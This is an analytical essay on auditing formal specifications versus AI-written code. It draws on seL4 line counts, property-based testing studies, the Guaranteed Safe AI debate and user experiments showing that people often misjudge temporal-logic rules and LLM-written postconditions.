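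Proving a whole system correct requires a complete and faultless specification. In *The Specification Spectrum*, Livshits says he thinks that for a messy real application, this specification is often much harder and longer to write than the application itself. The need for precision has moved into the specification, a problem he calls "specification inversion". He adds that the verified part of a system still has to work with unverified components such as databases and caches.

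He gives no measurements, and he compares writing a specification with writing a program. Only his claim about length applies to auditing, because an auditor has to read whatever somebody else wrote. A defender of specifications can accept that claim for messy applications and still recommend specifications for compilers and kernels.

He also notes that programmers who write code by hand develop a specification in their heads as they go. It follows that a person who receives both the code and the specification from an AI system has not done this, and has to work out what the software should do while auditing. This makes both kinds of audit harder, so it is not a reason to audit the code rather than the specification.

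In a December 2025 response to Kleppmann, Benjamin Congdon argues that reviewing an AI-written specification is no use to people who don't know the proof system well enough to find holes in it. He cites Kleppmann's guess that a few hundred people can write proofs like seL4's, and Wayne's joke that the world's experts in the specification language TLA+ would fit in a large school bus. Both remarks are about experts, and proof writers have skills that an auditor may never need. But finding holes in a specification takes more than understanding its notation, so Congdon's worry would remain even if many more people could read one.

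## The case for checking a few properties instead of a full specification

Most of the arguments on both sides concern specifications that cover everything a program does, but a specification can also cover very little. A bank could leave most of its software unspecified and still require that a transfer between two accounts never changes their combined balance. Programmers call a requirement like this a property. It must hold on every run, but it need not determine the result. Some researchers recommend auditing a few properties instead of a complete specification, and accept that these will not catch every error.

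A list of properties has a logical advantage for the auditor. Let W again be all the pairs of input and result that the users would accept, and let S₁ to Sₖ be the pairs that each of k properties allows. A program that satisfies every property stays within the overlap of these sets, and

```
W ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₖ    exactly when    W ⊆ S₁,  W ⊆ S₂,  …,  W ⊆ Sₖ
```

The list is therefore sound if each property is sound, so an auditor can go through the properties one at a time, asking whether the users want each. Completeness can't be checked this way. In the sorting example, reading the condition on order doesn't reveal that the rearrangement condition is missing. Choosing to check only a few properties means giving up completeness.

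### From tests to generated programs

Lahiri describes a range of formal statements, from a single test to a description that determines the whole program.

| Kind of statement | What it contains | How a computer uses it | What that covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | One input and its expected result | Runs the program on that input | That input |
| Code contract | Conditions in the programming language itself | Evaluates them while the program runs | Every input the program meets |
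| Logical contract | Conditions that may also use logical notation such as ∀ | Tries to prove that the program always meets them | Every input the precondition allows |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a small specialized language | Generates the program from it | Everything the language can describe |

A code contract catches an error only when the error occurs, and checking the contract slows the program. A proof rules out the error in advance but needs a richer specification. A team can combine the two by trying out a contract on tests before attempting a proof.

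Lahiri's request to "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 shows how little formal text can settle a misunderstanding. A typical AI-written program keeps one copy of each number. If the user wanted every repeated number gone, a contract of two lines rules that program out:

```
for every x in result:   x occurs exactly once in numbers
for every x in numbers:  if x occurs exactly once in numbers, x is in result
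```

The first line is enough to separate the two readings, because 2 occurs twice in the input and any result that contains it breaks the rule. The second line rules out the empty list, which would satisfy the first. Together they still allow [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4], since neither line restricts the order or how often a number may appear in the result.

A test that requires 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 to become 1, 3, 4 can also distinguish the readings. People who have never seen a formal specification can judge it, and it sets the order of the output for that input. But a program that removed only the numbers occurring exactly twice would pass the test and leave 5, 5, 5 unchanged, which violates the first line of the contract.

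Either method works only if somebody notices that the request is ambiguous. Lahiri suggests looking for inputs on which several AI-written programs for the same request give different outputs, which is how TiCoder picks the tests it shows to developers. If all the programs are based on the same misreading, this comparison won't reveal it.

According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of Lean specifications, the main difficulties in formalizing a request are deciding how strict to be and which reading to adopt. One request in the audit asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't make clear whether 3-5-2024 is acceptable. Checking a few properties makes strictness less of a problem, because a loose property can still be useful, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the properties don't cover single-digit months, whether they are accepted depends on how the program is written.

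Loose conditions catch some real bugs. Lahiri reports that AI-written postconditions caught one in eight real bugs in a benchmark of large Java projects. He expects more from class invariants, conditions a data structure must always satisfy, such as that a list's recorded length equals the number of items in it. He thinks a single well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications of individual functions.

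### A specification that generates the program

At the other end of Lahiri's range, the specification is complete and nobody writes a separate program. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) uses 3D, a language for describing the layout of binary messages such as those computers exchange over the internet. EverParse turns a 3D description into a C parser that provably accepts exactly the messages the description allows, so the auditor can read the description and ignore the C.

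One of their examples describes an optional field in the header of TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols. In outline, it comes to this:

```
Kind            one byte, must be 0, 1 or 2
if Kind = 2:
    Length      one byte
    MaxSegSize  two bytes, most significant byte first
```

In 3D, the letters BE at the end of a type name determine the order of the two bytes, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that a writer could easily forget the letters. The parser would then read 1,460 as 46,085, and the proof would still be valid. The example description also omits the official standard's rule that this field's length must be 4, so it accepts any value for the length.

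Fakhoury and colleagues had AI agents running on GPT-4 read the standards for 20 internet formats and write descriptions of them in the 3D language. They tested the descriptions on packets that Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, had labelled valid or invalid. For 11 of the formats, no description passed, mostly because Wireshark accepts packets that the standards forbid. After two of the researchers corrected the labels by hand, at least one description passed for every format.

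Some generated descriptions passed the tests but were still wrong. Experts had written 3D descriptions for seven of the formats, and a tool compared these with the generated ones. They matched for only two formats. For TCP and IPv4, the generated descriptions lacked rules that the experts had included. For the other three, the expert descriptions were wrong. The one for UDP, a much simpler protocol than TCP, is only about eight lines long, yet it lacked a constraint on the length field. Even people who know a specification language best can miss an omission in a short description written in it.

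The generated TCP description has 45 lines and the C parser has 615, although a person would probably write a shorter parser than a tool does. The experts' description has 161 lines. The generated description is shorter partly because it is missing rules, which shows that a specification can look easy to audit because it is incomplete.

Dodds counts parsers among the systems that are easy to specify. Message formats have so much in common that one small language can describe many of them, but there is no obvious equivalent for a railway's payroll. For most software, the choice is therefore among the other levels of Lahiri's range.

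### Going straight from properties to the program

Hypothesis is a Python library for property-based testing. The programmer writes a property as a short function, and the library generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. *Properties for the People* (Pierce, 2026) gives the example that reversing a list twice must return the original list. This property catches a reversal routine that loses an item but misses one that returns its input unchanged.

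In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) distinguishes properties, specifications, implementations and reality. A property is something that should always or never be true, a specification describes what the system does, and an implementation does it. Reality is what people care about in the end. He considers each gap between these levels a substantial difficulty for formal methods. The testing tool Hypothesis skips the specification and checks properties directly against the implementation. It runs the real program rather than a simplified copy, but covers only the inputs it tries.

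Hatfield-Dodds's main objection to some proposals for making AI systems safe is the gap between a formal text and reality. One such proposal combines a model of the world, a specification of safety and a proof that the AI system is safe according to both. He replies that somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time listing the dangers and asking directly whether each could arise. He says he likes formal verification as one method among several but objects to exaggerated claims for it.

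He also mocks the idea of requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans, because biologists are nowhere near defining what that means. A narrower property, that a machine makes only sequences on an approved list, would be easy to state and check, but somebody would still have to audit the list. A short property can also leave out things that matter in practice, as the bank's rule about balances doesn't cover whether the customer authorised the transfer.

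Pierce thinks the main difficulty is writing properties. He reports that developers at the trading firm Jane Street mostly use a few patterns, such as comparing two implementations or checking that decoding reverses encoding. In a keynote at a programming languages conference, Kim (2026) proposed turning recurring patterns into templates. Familiar patterns should also be easier to audit, but someone still has to decide which property matters most for a particular program. Pierce wants AI tools to help with this, not to write specifications by themselves.

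### What the chosen properties leave out

Companies that use formal proof already choose how much to prove. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* divides the use of SPARK into five levels:

- Stone: the code follows the rules of the SPARK language.
- Bronze: the program never reads data that it has not initialized.
- Silver: the program has no run-time errors, such as division by zero.
- Gold: the program keeps certain key properties, for example that it moves between states only in permitted ways.
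- Platinum: the program meets all its functional requirements.

AdaCore recommends Silver as the default for critical software and says that Platinum is "seldom applicable" because it costs so much. An auditor has little to read at Silver, since freedom from run-time errors means the same for every program. But a sorting routine that always returns an empty list could reach Silver.

Anything the chosen properties don't cover goes unaudited unless someone also examines the output. AdaCore expects teams to review the SPARK parts of a program less and to review and test the remaining code more thoroughly. That works because teams can see which code the tools have not analysed, but it is much harder to see which behaviours a list of properties misses.

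An experiment by Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, shows how much depends on the choice. They tested 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. One AI agent wrote its first properties from the requirements before it looked at the code, and another worked from the code alone. An AI reviewer, which did not know which agent had written which test, counted 169 distinct bugs:

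| Found by | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Both agents | 70 |
| Only the agent that started from the requirements | 56 |
| Only the agent that worked from the code | 43 |

A team that relied only on the properties from the code would have missed a third of these bugs, and a team that relied only on the properties from the requirements would have missed a quarter. The total excludes bugs that neither agent found. The agent that started from the requirements was better at finding wrong calculations and steps in the wrong order, while the other more often found inputs that the program mishandled. The reviewer may have misjudged some of the bugs, and the agents had different instructions, so the source of the properties may not explain the whole difference.

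Shukla and colleagues also point out that a reviewer can compare a list of properties with the requirements without reading the code. Their agent writes its list in plain English, so reviewers don't have to read formal notation, but a reviewer who reads only the list has to trust that the tests match it.

A chosen property can also be wrong. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent proposed properties for 100 Python packages and reported any violations. One property was that Easter falls on a Sunday. A date library violated it for the Julian calendar, but its maintainers replied that this was intended because the calendars differ.

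Two of the researchers examined a sample of 50 reports and concluded that 56% described real bugs. Before they discussed their disagreements, their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even with a short property and a concrete violation to look at, they often disagreed about whether the program was wrong.

### Where the three views part

People who favour complete specifications, their critics, and people who prefer a few properties disagree mainly about six things:

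- Length. Turner and Gonzalez doubt that a detailed specification can be much shorter than the code. A list of properties can be as short as its writer likes, but the less it covers, the more of the output someone has to examine.
- Reading accuracy. De Moura is more optimistic than Congdon that non-experts can learn to read specifications well enough to audit them.
- Notations for non-specialists. If restricted English or tables let the people who know what a system should do audit its specification themselves, Congdon's objection loses much of its force.
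- Errors that get through. Critics expect faults in verified software to come from wrong specifications and untrue assumptions. For people who check only a few properties, the question is how many serious faults lie outside them.
- Checks that replace reading. Tests, comparisons between two specifications and searches for counterexamples may find defects that readers miss, as they did in the experts' 3D descriptions. The better these checks are, the less it matters how well people read.
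- Specifications written by AI systems. Kleppmann is willing to let AI help with writing and translating specifications, and Pierce does not want it to write them alone. Their difference matters less if people can reliably judge a specification that they could not have written.

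## How much text has to be trusted

Turner claimed in 1979 that a specification would be about as long as the program it describes. Several verification projects have since published line counts, and those for the seL4 kernel are the most detailed. Its developers produced two specifications in Isabelle. The abstract specification describes what each operation does for the programs that use the kernel. The executable specification, which a tool generated from a Haskell prototype, also describes how the kernel does it. In 2009 the team proved that the C code follows the executable specification, and that the executable specification follows the abstract one.

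The abstract specification of seL4 has 4,900 lines, 56% as many as the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers only 7,500 lines of the C because it omits the 1,200 that start the kernel. The specification is 65% as long as the verified code. The developers compared it instead with the 15,000 lines of Isabelle that a tool had generated from the C, which are in the same notation as the specification and about three times as long.

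The one-third figure measures how much detail the specification drops. The 65% matters more to an auditor, whose alternative is to read the C rather than an Isabelle translation of it. Trustworthy Systems estimates that the 200,000 lines of proof would fill 3,500 A4 pages. At that rate, the specification would fill about 86 pages and the verified C about 131.

| System | Specification | Code | Proof | Specification ÷ code |
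|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, an operating-system kernel | 4,900 lines | 8,700 lines | 200,000 lines | 56% |
| CompCert, a C compiler | about 4,200 | about 5,900 | about 32,000 | 71% |
| IronFleet, two programs that each run across several computers | about 1,400 | about 5,100 | about 39,000 | 27% |

The counts cover different things. The proof figure for seL4 includes general libraries and tools. The CompCert figures come from a 2009 breakdown by Xavier Leroy, its main developer. It covers 42,000 lines of Rocq and leaves out parts in other languages, such as the parser. His specification count also includes definitions of every language the compiler uses on the way from C to machine code. An auditor needs only the first and last of these definitions, so 71% is too high.

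IronFleet, a Microsoft Research project, has the lowest ratio. The requirements for each of its two programs take up fewer than 100 lines, and much of the remaining specification describes things both programs share, such as how computers send each other messages.

The specification is also a small part of the text in the two AI-written examples, de Moura's function on trees and the fast power program in SPARK, but both programs are tiny.

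### Longer code, longer specifications

Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013), in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, compared the sizes of seL4's C code and its two specifications for each operation that a program can request. They counted lines in a uniform layout, including only the parts of each text that the operation uses.

The sizes of the specifications and the C code rise together almost in a straight line. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the sizes of the abstract specification and the C code, and 0.95 between those of the executable specification and the C code, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

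Staples and colleagues also tried to predict size from the user manual, using function points, a standard measure of how much a piece of software does for its users. Function points had a correlation of only 0.19 with the size of the C code and 0.31 with the size of the abstract specification, and neither was statistically significant. How much an operation does for its users was therefore a poor guide to the length of its formal description. The study covers a single system whose operations share code, so the same lines may count towards several operations and make the sizes look more closely related than they are.

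A high correlation doesn't mean that the two texts are equally long. If the relationship is a straight line, then

```
lines of specification  ≈  a + b × lines of code
specification ÷ code    ≈  b + a ÷ lines of code
```

Here a is the fixed text that any specification needs, and b is the number of extra lines of specification for each line of code. Turner in effect claims that b is about 1. The ratios for the whole of seL4 suggest that its b is clearly lower. For sorting, b is close to 0, since a longer and faster program can meet the same specification.

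When a program is very small, the fixed text makes up most of the specification. Bugrara (2019), in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, specified functions in the style of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. One function returns the number it receives. The program is 6 lines long and its specification is 12, most of which describe how the blockchain encodes the number and reports success. Bugrara doubts that verification is useful when the specification is "longer or more difficult to read than the program itself".

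His specifications also contain limits that an auditor has to notice. One specification covers a function that returns the length of a block of data. He couldn't quickly work out the largest length the blockchain could handle, so he chose a bound of 2¹⁶ bytes, and the proof does not apply to longer data. Some specifications of this kind must also name a position in the compiled program. Somebody has to update that position whenever the programmer recompiles, and a wrong one could let a faulty program through.

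### One property, full behaviour or a second program

People who disagree about length often have different kinds of specification in mind. The seL4 team has written three kinds for the same kernel:

- A single property. Integrity, for example, means that no program can change data without authorisation. The theorem takes a few lines once its terms have definitions.
- The full behaviour. The abstract specification covers everything that programs can observe the kernel doing, including its error messages.
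- A reference implementation, which is a simpler program that the real one has to match. The Haskell prototype has 5,700 lines, and the executable specification generated from it has 13,000 lines of Isabelle, or 87% of the length of the translated C.

The scheduler, which is the part of the kernel that decides what runs next, shows what the extra length buys. In the abstract specification of 2009 it comes to this:

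```
choose any thread that is ready to run, and switch to it
or
switch to the idle thread
```

The idle thread is a sequence of instructions that does nothing useful. A scheduler that always picked it would satisfy the shorter specification, just as a routine that always returns the empty list satisfies a rule that output be in ascending order. To check that urgent work goes first, an auditor has to read the longer, executable specification, which requires the kernel to search its queues from the highest priority down.

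A reference implementation can be very short if a slow and obvious method exists, as it does for computing powers. The one for seL4 is long because a kernel has many features, and each needs its own description, however simple.

Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between code size and specification size "might appear worrisome: large code will have large specs". They recommend proving smaller, more standard properties about the large specification. The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months, which the team estimates is a tenth of the effort needed to prove integrity directly on the C code. People who need only integrity can read the theorem and the definitions behind it instead of the descriptions of every operation. The theorem guarantees less than the full specification, because a kernel that refused every request would also preserve integrity.

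Proving a property can also require more detail in the specification beneath it. The team wanted to prove confidentiality, meaning that no program can learn another's data without permission. If a specification lets the scheduler choose any thread, an implementation could base the choice on a secret, and a program could learn the secret by watching which thread runs. The team spent about 18.5 person-months removing such open choices from the abstract specification and updating the proofs.

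### What a one-line theorem rests on

The main theorem about seL4 fits on one line: the C program refines the abstract specification. "Refines" means that whatever the C program does, as far as users can see, is something the abstract specification allows. Anyone who accepts this theorem as a reason to run the kernel is also accepting the following:

| Part | What it contains | Size in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
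| Theorem | The C program refines the abstract specification | 1 line |
| Definitions specific to the kernel | The abstract specification | 4,900 lines |
| Kernel code outside the proof | Start-up code in C, and assembly code | 1,200 + 600 lines |
| Definitions that other projects can reuse | The meaning of "refines", a model of the C language, and Isabelle's numbers, lists and sets | Not in the total |
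| Assumptions about the environment | The compiler translates the C correctly, the processor works as its model describes, and the kernel manages the processor's caches properly | A list, with no line count |

The parts specific to seL4 total about 6,700 lines, compared with 9,300 for the whole kernel, including its assembly code. Someone who audits the one-line theorem instead of the kernel therefore reads a little over a quarter less text, before counting the reusable definitions. A code reviewer needs some of those definitions too, because reviewing C requires knowing what C means.

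The table omits the executable specification, which is more than twice as long as the abstract one, because readers don't have to trust it. The proof connects the C to the executable specification and the executable specification to the abstract one, so an error in the executable specification could not make the theorem false. Proof also removes the need to check some assumptions. The integrity theorem assumes that the kernel's internal data is in good order, a condition with a long definition. The team proved that every kernel operation preserves this order, so people who apply the theorem have to check only that their access policy has the right form. They still depend on the start-up code to put the data in order initially.

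Extending a proof can therefore reduce the amount of text that has to be trusted. The team later spent about two person-years extending the proof from the C to the machine code. Klein and colleagues explain that neither the C nor its translation into Isabelle now has to be right, because the theorem is about the program that the processor runs. The proof no longer assumes that the compiler is correct, but it does assume that a model of the processor's instructions is. If AI systems make proofs much easier to produce, as Kleppmann expects, teams could use them to reduce the number of assumptions as well as to verify more programs.

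The length of a statement is a poor guide to how much its reader has to look up. Klein and colleagues counted the distinct definitions involved in each of the lemmas, or intermediate theorems, in the seL4 proofs. Lemmas about the abstract specification involve up to around 1,200. The counts exclude definitions that the proof never uses, so a reader who started from the statement alone could have to look up more.

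### Models of the physical world

The assumptions in the last row of the table are a small model of the world outside the program. A proof that uses such a model supports a conclusion about the world only if both parts of this chain hold:

```
what really happens  ⊆  what the model allows  ⊆  what is safe
```

A person has to judge the first part, because the proof establishes only the second. That judgment is easy if the model allows nearly everything. The seL4 proofs assume that other programs may do anything to the memory they can reach. This assumption takes little text to state and also covers malicious programs.

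A more definite assumption can turn out to be false. The model of seL4's hardware implied that a device could not interrupt the kernel once the kernel had blocked that device's signals, but on one development board such interrupts arrived frequently. If the team had trusted the model, they could have deleted the code that handled these interrupts because it seemed useless. They could change the model to include the faulty behaviour only because somebody had seen it on the board.

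Any limit on the kernel's response time also depends on a model of how long instructions take. The team calculated that the kernel might take up to 481 microseconds to respond to an interrupt, about five times the longest response they observed, which was 95 microseconds. Manufacturers give only a range of times for many instructions, so the calculation had to assume the worst to produce a safe limit.

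These are models of a single chip. Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed in 2024, applies the same idea to what AI systems do in the world. It combines a world model, a safety specification and a proof, and is the kind of proposal that Hatfield-Dodds criticized. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. Somebody has to audit both the world model and the specification, and a world model that an AI system learned from data may contain little that a person can read.

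Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, argues that nobody will obtain strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best, he thinks, there will be guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods.

Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe systems together with Max Tegmark, replied with the example of bridges. About 5 million are in use, some have lasted for centuries, and engineers know where their equations and materials tables stop being valid. An AI system could design a bridge and prove in Lean that the design follows the engineers' rules. Anyone could then check the proof without trusting the designer.

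Under this reply, the proof would show that the design follows the rules, but the evidence that such bridges stay up would still come from experience. In the discussion that followed, one critic pointed out that this experience comes from engineers who wanted their bridges to stand. He thought he could design a bridge that met every rule and still collapsed. Omohundro agreed that current rules would not protect against a powerful adversary, and proposed proving that a design is safe against every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. The auditor would then have to judge whether that class includes the attackers who matter.

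The two sides also discussed the ship that lost power in 2024 and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Another critic asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power for long enough to hit something. A model based on fundamental physics would be impossible to work with. A proof based on a circuit diagram would be trivial, because the diagram assumes that power sources never fail. No level of detail in between is obviously right, so an auditor has no standard for deciding whether a world model includes enough.

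Omohundro conceded that proofs can't prevent physical failures, but said they could bound how probable failures are and how much damage they do. He also said that he and Tegmark mainly want proofs for more mundane purposes, such as secure software and trustworthy records of where a component came from. Dickson's objection is much weaker for these uses because the theorems are mostly about programs and data. It is strongest against theorems about harm, which need a world model that is both detailed and right about unusual events. The Baltimore case suggests that people will not agree on how much detail is enough.

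People can audit a world model without reading it, by comparing its predictions with measurements. That works for ordinary conditions, which produce plenty of measurements, but it works badly for rare accidents and for adversaries, who look for the cases nobody measured. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, calls even the most precise specification at best "a shadow on the wall", partly because of the uncertainties of the physical world.

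### When length favours the specification

For seL4, auditing the specification instead of the code reduces the reading only modestly in a single audit. Both kinds of auditor have to read the 1,800 lines that the proof does not cover, so the comparison is between 4,900 lines of Isabelle and 7,500 lines of C. The specification is quicker to read only if a line of Isabelle takes less than about one and a half times as long as a line of C. That margin is narrow, even though Dodds counts microkernels among the systems best suited to specification. The advantage grows with each new version of the code that does not change the specification.

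Shared specifications can reduce how much text each project has to audit. The article in Communications of the ACM proposes "big" specifications of components that many systems use, such as processor instruction sets, cryptographic libraries and databases. It estimates that writing 8 to 10 of them would take 100 to 120 person-years, or roughly 10 to 15 person-years each, whereas seL4's abstract specification took about 4 person-months. If thousands of projects relied on the same specifications, each would have to audit only what it added. An error in a shared specification would affect all the projects that relied on it, but far more people would have a reason to look for it.

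Before choosing what to read, a team can make the same count as for seL4, comparing the amount of text in the system-specific definitions and the code outside the proof with the amount in the whole program. This comparison favors auditing the specification for a compression library, but not for Bugrara's one-line functions or a railway payroll. When the theorem is about physical harm, the specification's total should also include the world model, which may be longer than the program.

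## How accurately people read formal notation

Line counts measure how much an auditor has to read, but an audit also depends on how much the auditor understands. Snook (2001), in *Exploring the Barriers to Formal Specification*, compared how well people understand a specification and the program that implements it. In earlier interviews, experienced users of formal methods at five companies told him that ordinary software engineers have no real difficulty reading specifications, and that writing them is the hard part. Some added that their engineers might find reading easy because the companies recruit people who will understand the notation.

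### A specification and its program side by side

Snook tested the claim on 36 second-year computer science students who had taken courses of similar length on formal methods and Java. Half of them, chosen at random, received a specification in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. The specification described vehicles moving along roads and across junctions. The other half received a Java program that implemented it. Neither text had comments. The students described the system in their own words. A marker who did not know which text each student had read gave a point for each of 22 facts, such as that two vehicles cannot occupy the same position.

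| | Z specification | Java program |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 18 | 18 |
| Mean score out of 22 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Lowest and highest score | 3 and 15 | 3 and 17 |
| Mean time | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

The students who read Z and those who read Java both scored about 40%, so neither text was easy to understand without comments. Snook concluded that formal specifications are no more difficult to understand than code, but the experiment had too few students to rule out a moderate difference. Snook calculated with 95% confidence that Z readers would on average score at most 2.2 marks less than Java readers, and 2.2 marks is a quarter of the Java readers' mean score.

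The students had probably read more code than formal notation, which favoured the Java group. In a separate poll of 116 students, 76% said they disliked the formal notations they had learned, and 33% disliked UML, a notation for drawing software designs. The experiment also removed the main advantage of a specification, which is that it can leave out the method, as a specification of sorting does. Snook gave the Z and the Java the same structure to compare only the notations, and formal methods experts told him that the Z seemed to be derived from the code. The Z describes each movement of a vehicle much as the program carries it out.

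The students also had to describe the system rather than look for faults in it, but the experiment accidentally gave some evidence about faults too. Snook had tested the Java by running it but had checked the Z only by reading it, and he later discovered three errors in the Z. Two were trivial, and the third was that two parts of the specification wrongly used `pickRoad` as a function. None of the 18 readers commented on any of the errors. Snook assumes that they worked out what he had meant, perhaps without realising that anything was wrong. That ability helps a reader understand a system, but it makes an auditor likely to miss the mistake.

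Snook's thesis includes a corrected version, which passed a type checker, a program that checks whether the parts of a specification fit together. In outline, part of it comes to this:

```
a road consists of:                    its length
(a, b) is in goesto when:              road a leads to road b
a vehicle on road c may turn into:     any road r with (r, c) in goesto
```

The last line has the roads the wrong way round. It selects the roads that lead to c, so a vehicle at the end of c would jump to the start of a road that leads into c. The first line is also wrong. Z treats two records with the same contents as the same record, so the specification can't describe a town that has two roads of equal length. The students' version also had this second fault, which is missing from Snook's list of errors. The Java program has neither fault.

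### A rule that is tempting to approve

An auditor has to decide whether a specification allows anything unacceptable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) studied this task for rules that control robots. Researchers often recommend such rules because people can supposedly understand them. *STL* examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, a family of notations for describing how things change over time. None had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

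In their own experiment, 62 people looked at maps of a simple game of capture the flag. With each map came a rule that restricted how the blue team could move, and the participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which has two main operators:

```
G[a,b](p)    p is true at every step from a to b
F[a,b](p)    p is true at one or more steps from a to b
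```

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, later ran a similar experiment with a slightly different game. Blue wins by reaching a goal within 30 steps without ever coming within one square of a red player. The red players don't move. A rule for this game might be:

```
F[0,30](blue is at the goal)  and
G[0,20](blue is more than one square away from every red player)
```

This rule mentions both things blue needs to do, but its second line stops applying after step 20. Blue could wander about, pass right next to a red player at step 23 and reach the goal at step 28, which obeys the rule but loses. A reader may miss this and be tempted to approve the rule after imagining only a winning plan that it allows, such as blue walking to the goal in 16 steps and keeping well away from red.

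Let S be the set of plans that the rule allows and W the set of plans that win. The reader has established only the first of these statements, but approving the rule requires the second:

```
S and W overlap       (at least one allowed plan wins)
S ⊆ W                 (every allowed plan wins)
```

One losing plan is enough to reject the rule, but no number of winning examples is enough to approve it, because every plan the rule allows must win. That requirement is also the definition of a complete specification, so the participants were judging completeness.

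On average, the participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment were right 45% of the time. They chose between three answers: the rule guarantees a win, it allows a loss, or no plan can obey it. Random guessing would have scored about 33%. Half the rules guaranteed a win, so someone who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant. Participants were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

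### Making people work through examples

Hurley and colleagues tried to prevent this mistake by making people work through examples. They asked 55 people to approve or reject ten rules each, so guessing would have scored 50%. One group just judged the rules. The other two groups had to draw plans on the map before answering. They needed three winning plans that obeyed a rule to approve it, or one losing plan that obeyed it to reject it. For one of these two groups, a program checked whether each plan obeyed the rule.

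| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew plans | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew plans, with a program checking them | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing plans took about twice as long, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Each group had 18 people or fewer, so the study could have missed a small benefit. The overall average of 65% excludes eight people who gave up and four who took part while thinking aloud, so it may be higher than the whole group would have achieved.

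In the group whose plans nobody checked, 34% of the plans broke the rule they were supposed to obey. When a rule allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed it than people who correctly rejected it. Many of those who approved a bad rule therefore understood it well enough to follow it, but did not find a losing plan that it allowed. Some of those who rejected it were right for the wrong reason, because the rule forbade the losing plan they had drawn.

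One participant imagined the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the rule made that impossible, the participant checked whether the robot could still fail to reach the goal in time. An audit requires this kind of search for a losing plan. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people whose jobs involve finding exceptions, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, might be better at auditing rules than formal methods experts, but they did not test this.

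Neither experiment had a group that audited the output, for example by watching the robot play or reading its control program, so they can't show that people would have done better without a specification. Most participants were also new to formal methods and had only a short introduction to the notation. Siu and colleagues warn against applying their figures directly to people who check real robots.

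### Whether the symbols are the problem

Siu and colleagues showed each rule as a formula, as English text with one condition on each line, or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols did not cause most of these mistakes. The English was a direct translation of the formula, so languages designed from the start for non-specialists might still do better.

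Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, with two colleagues, avoided unfamiliar notation altogether. They showed 86 Python programmers short Python functions, each with a description and a postcondition that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written in Python. The programmers had to decide whether the postcondition was correct. One function in the collection from which the researchers drew their examples reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. An AI system wrote a postcondition for it that comes to this:

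```
if the answer is yes, the list contains some i and j with
    i != j    and    |i − j| < threshold
```

The condition `i != j` is meant to stop the postcondition from comparing a number with itself. But `i` and `j` are the numbers themselves, not their positions, so the condition also excludes pairs of equal numbers. If the list is 5, 5 and the threshold is 1, the right answer is yes, but the postcondition rejects it. The postcondition also requires nothing when the function answers no, so a function that always answers no would satisfy it.

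The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. Each programmer saw the two kinds equally often, so their overall accuracy was about 62%, close to the 65% in the experiment by Hurley and colleagues. Knowing the notation well evidently did not prevent these errors.

When ten developers thought aloud while doing the same task, they often compared the parts of a postcondition directly with the wording of the description. That works for finding missing requirements, but less well when every requirement seems to be there and one is slightly wrong, as with `i != j`.

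Kaufman and Murali count a postcondition as correct if it never rejects a right answer, so their accuracy figures measure how well programmers judge soundness. One of their correct postconditions, for a function that returns the elements two lists share, requires every element of the result to be in both lists and the result to be in order without repeats. An empty list satisfies it even when the lists share elements, just as it satisfied the similar postcondition that Lahiri's expert reviewers called strong. Kaufman and Murali counted programmers who accepted their postcondition as right whether or not they had noticed this gap.

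The programmers also rated how completely each postcondition described the function. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the share of deliberately introduced bugs that the postcondition would catch.

English explanations of the postconditions did not improve accuracy overall. Programmers who read poor explanations were less accurate than those who read good ones. They were also more confident than those who had no explanation, averaging 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99. These results support de Moura's objection to relying on translations and make the risk that Kleppmann calls manageable look more serious. Newer AI systems may write better explanations than those in the experiment, but a reader who trusts an explanation has less reason to look for cases where it is wrong.

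### Readers who have studied the notation

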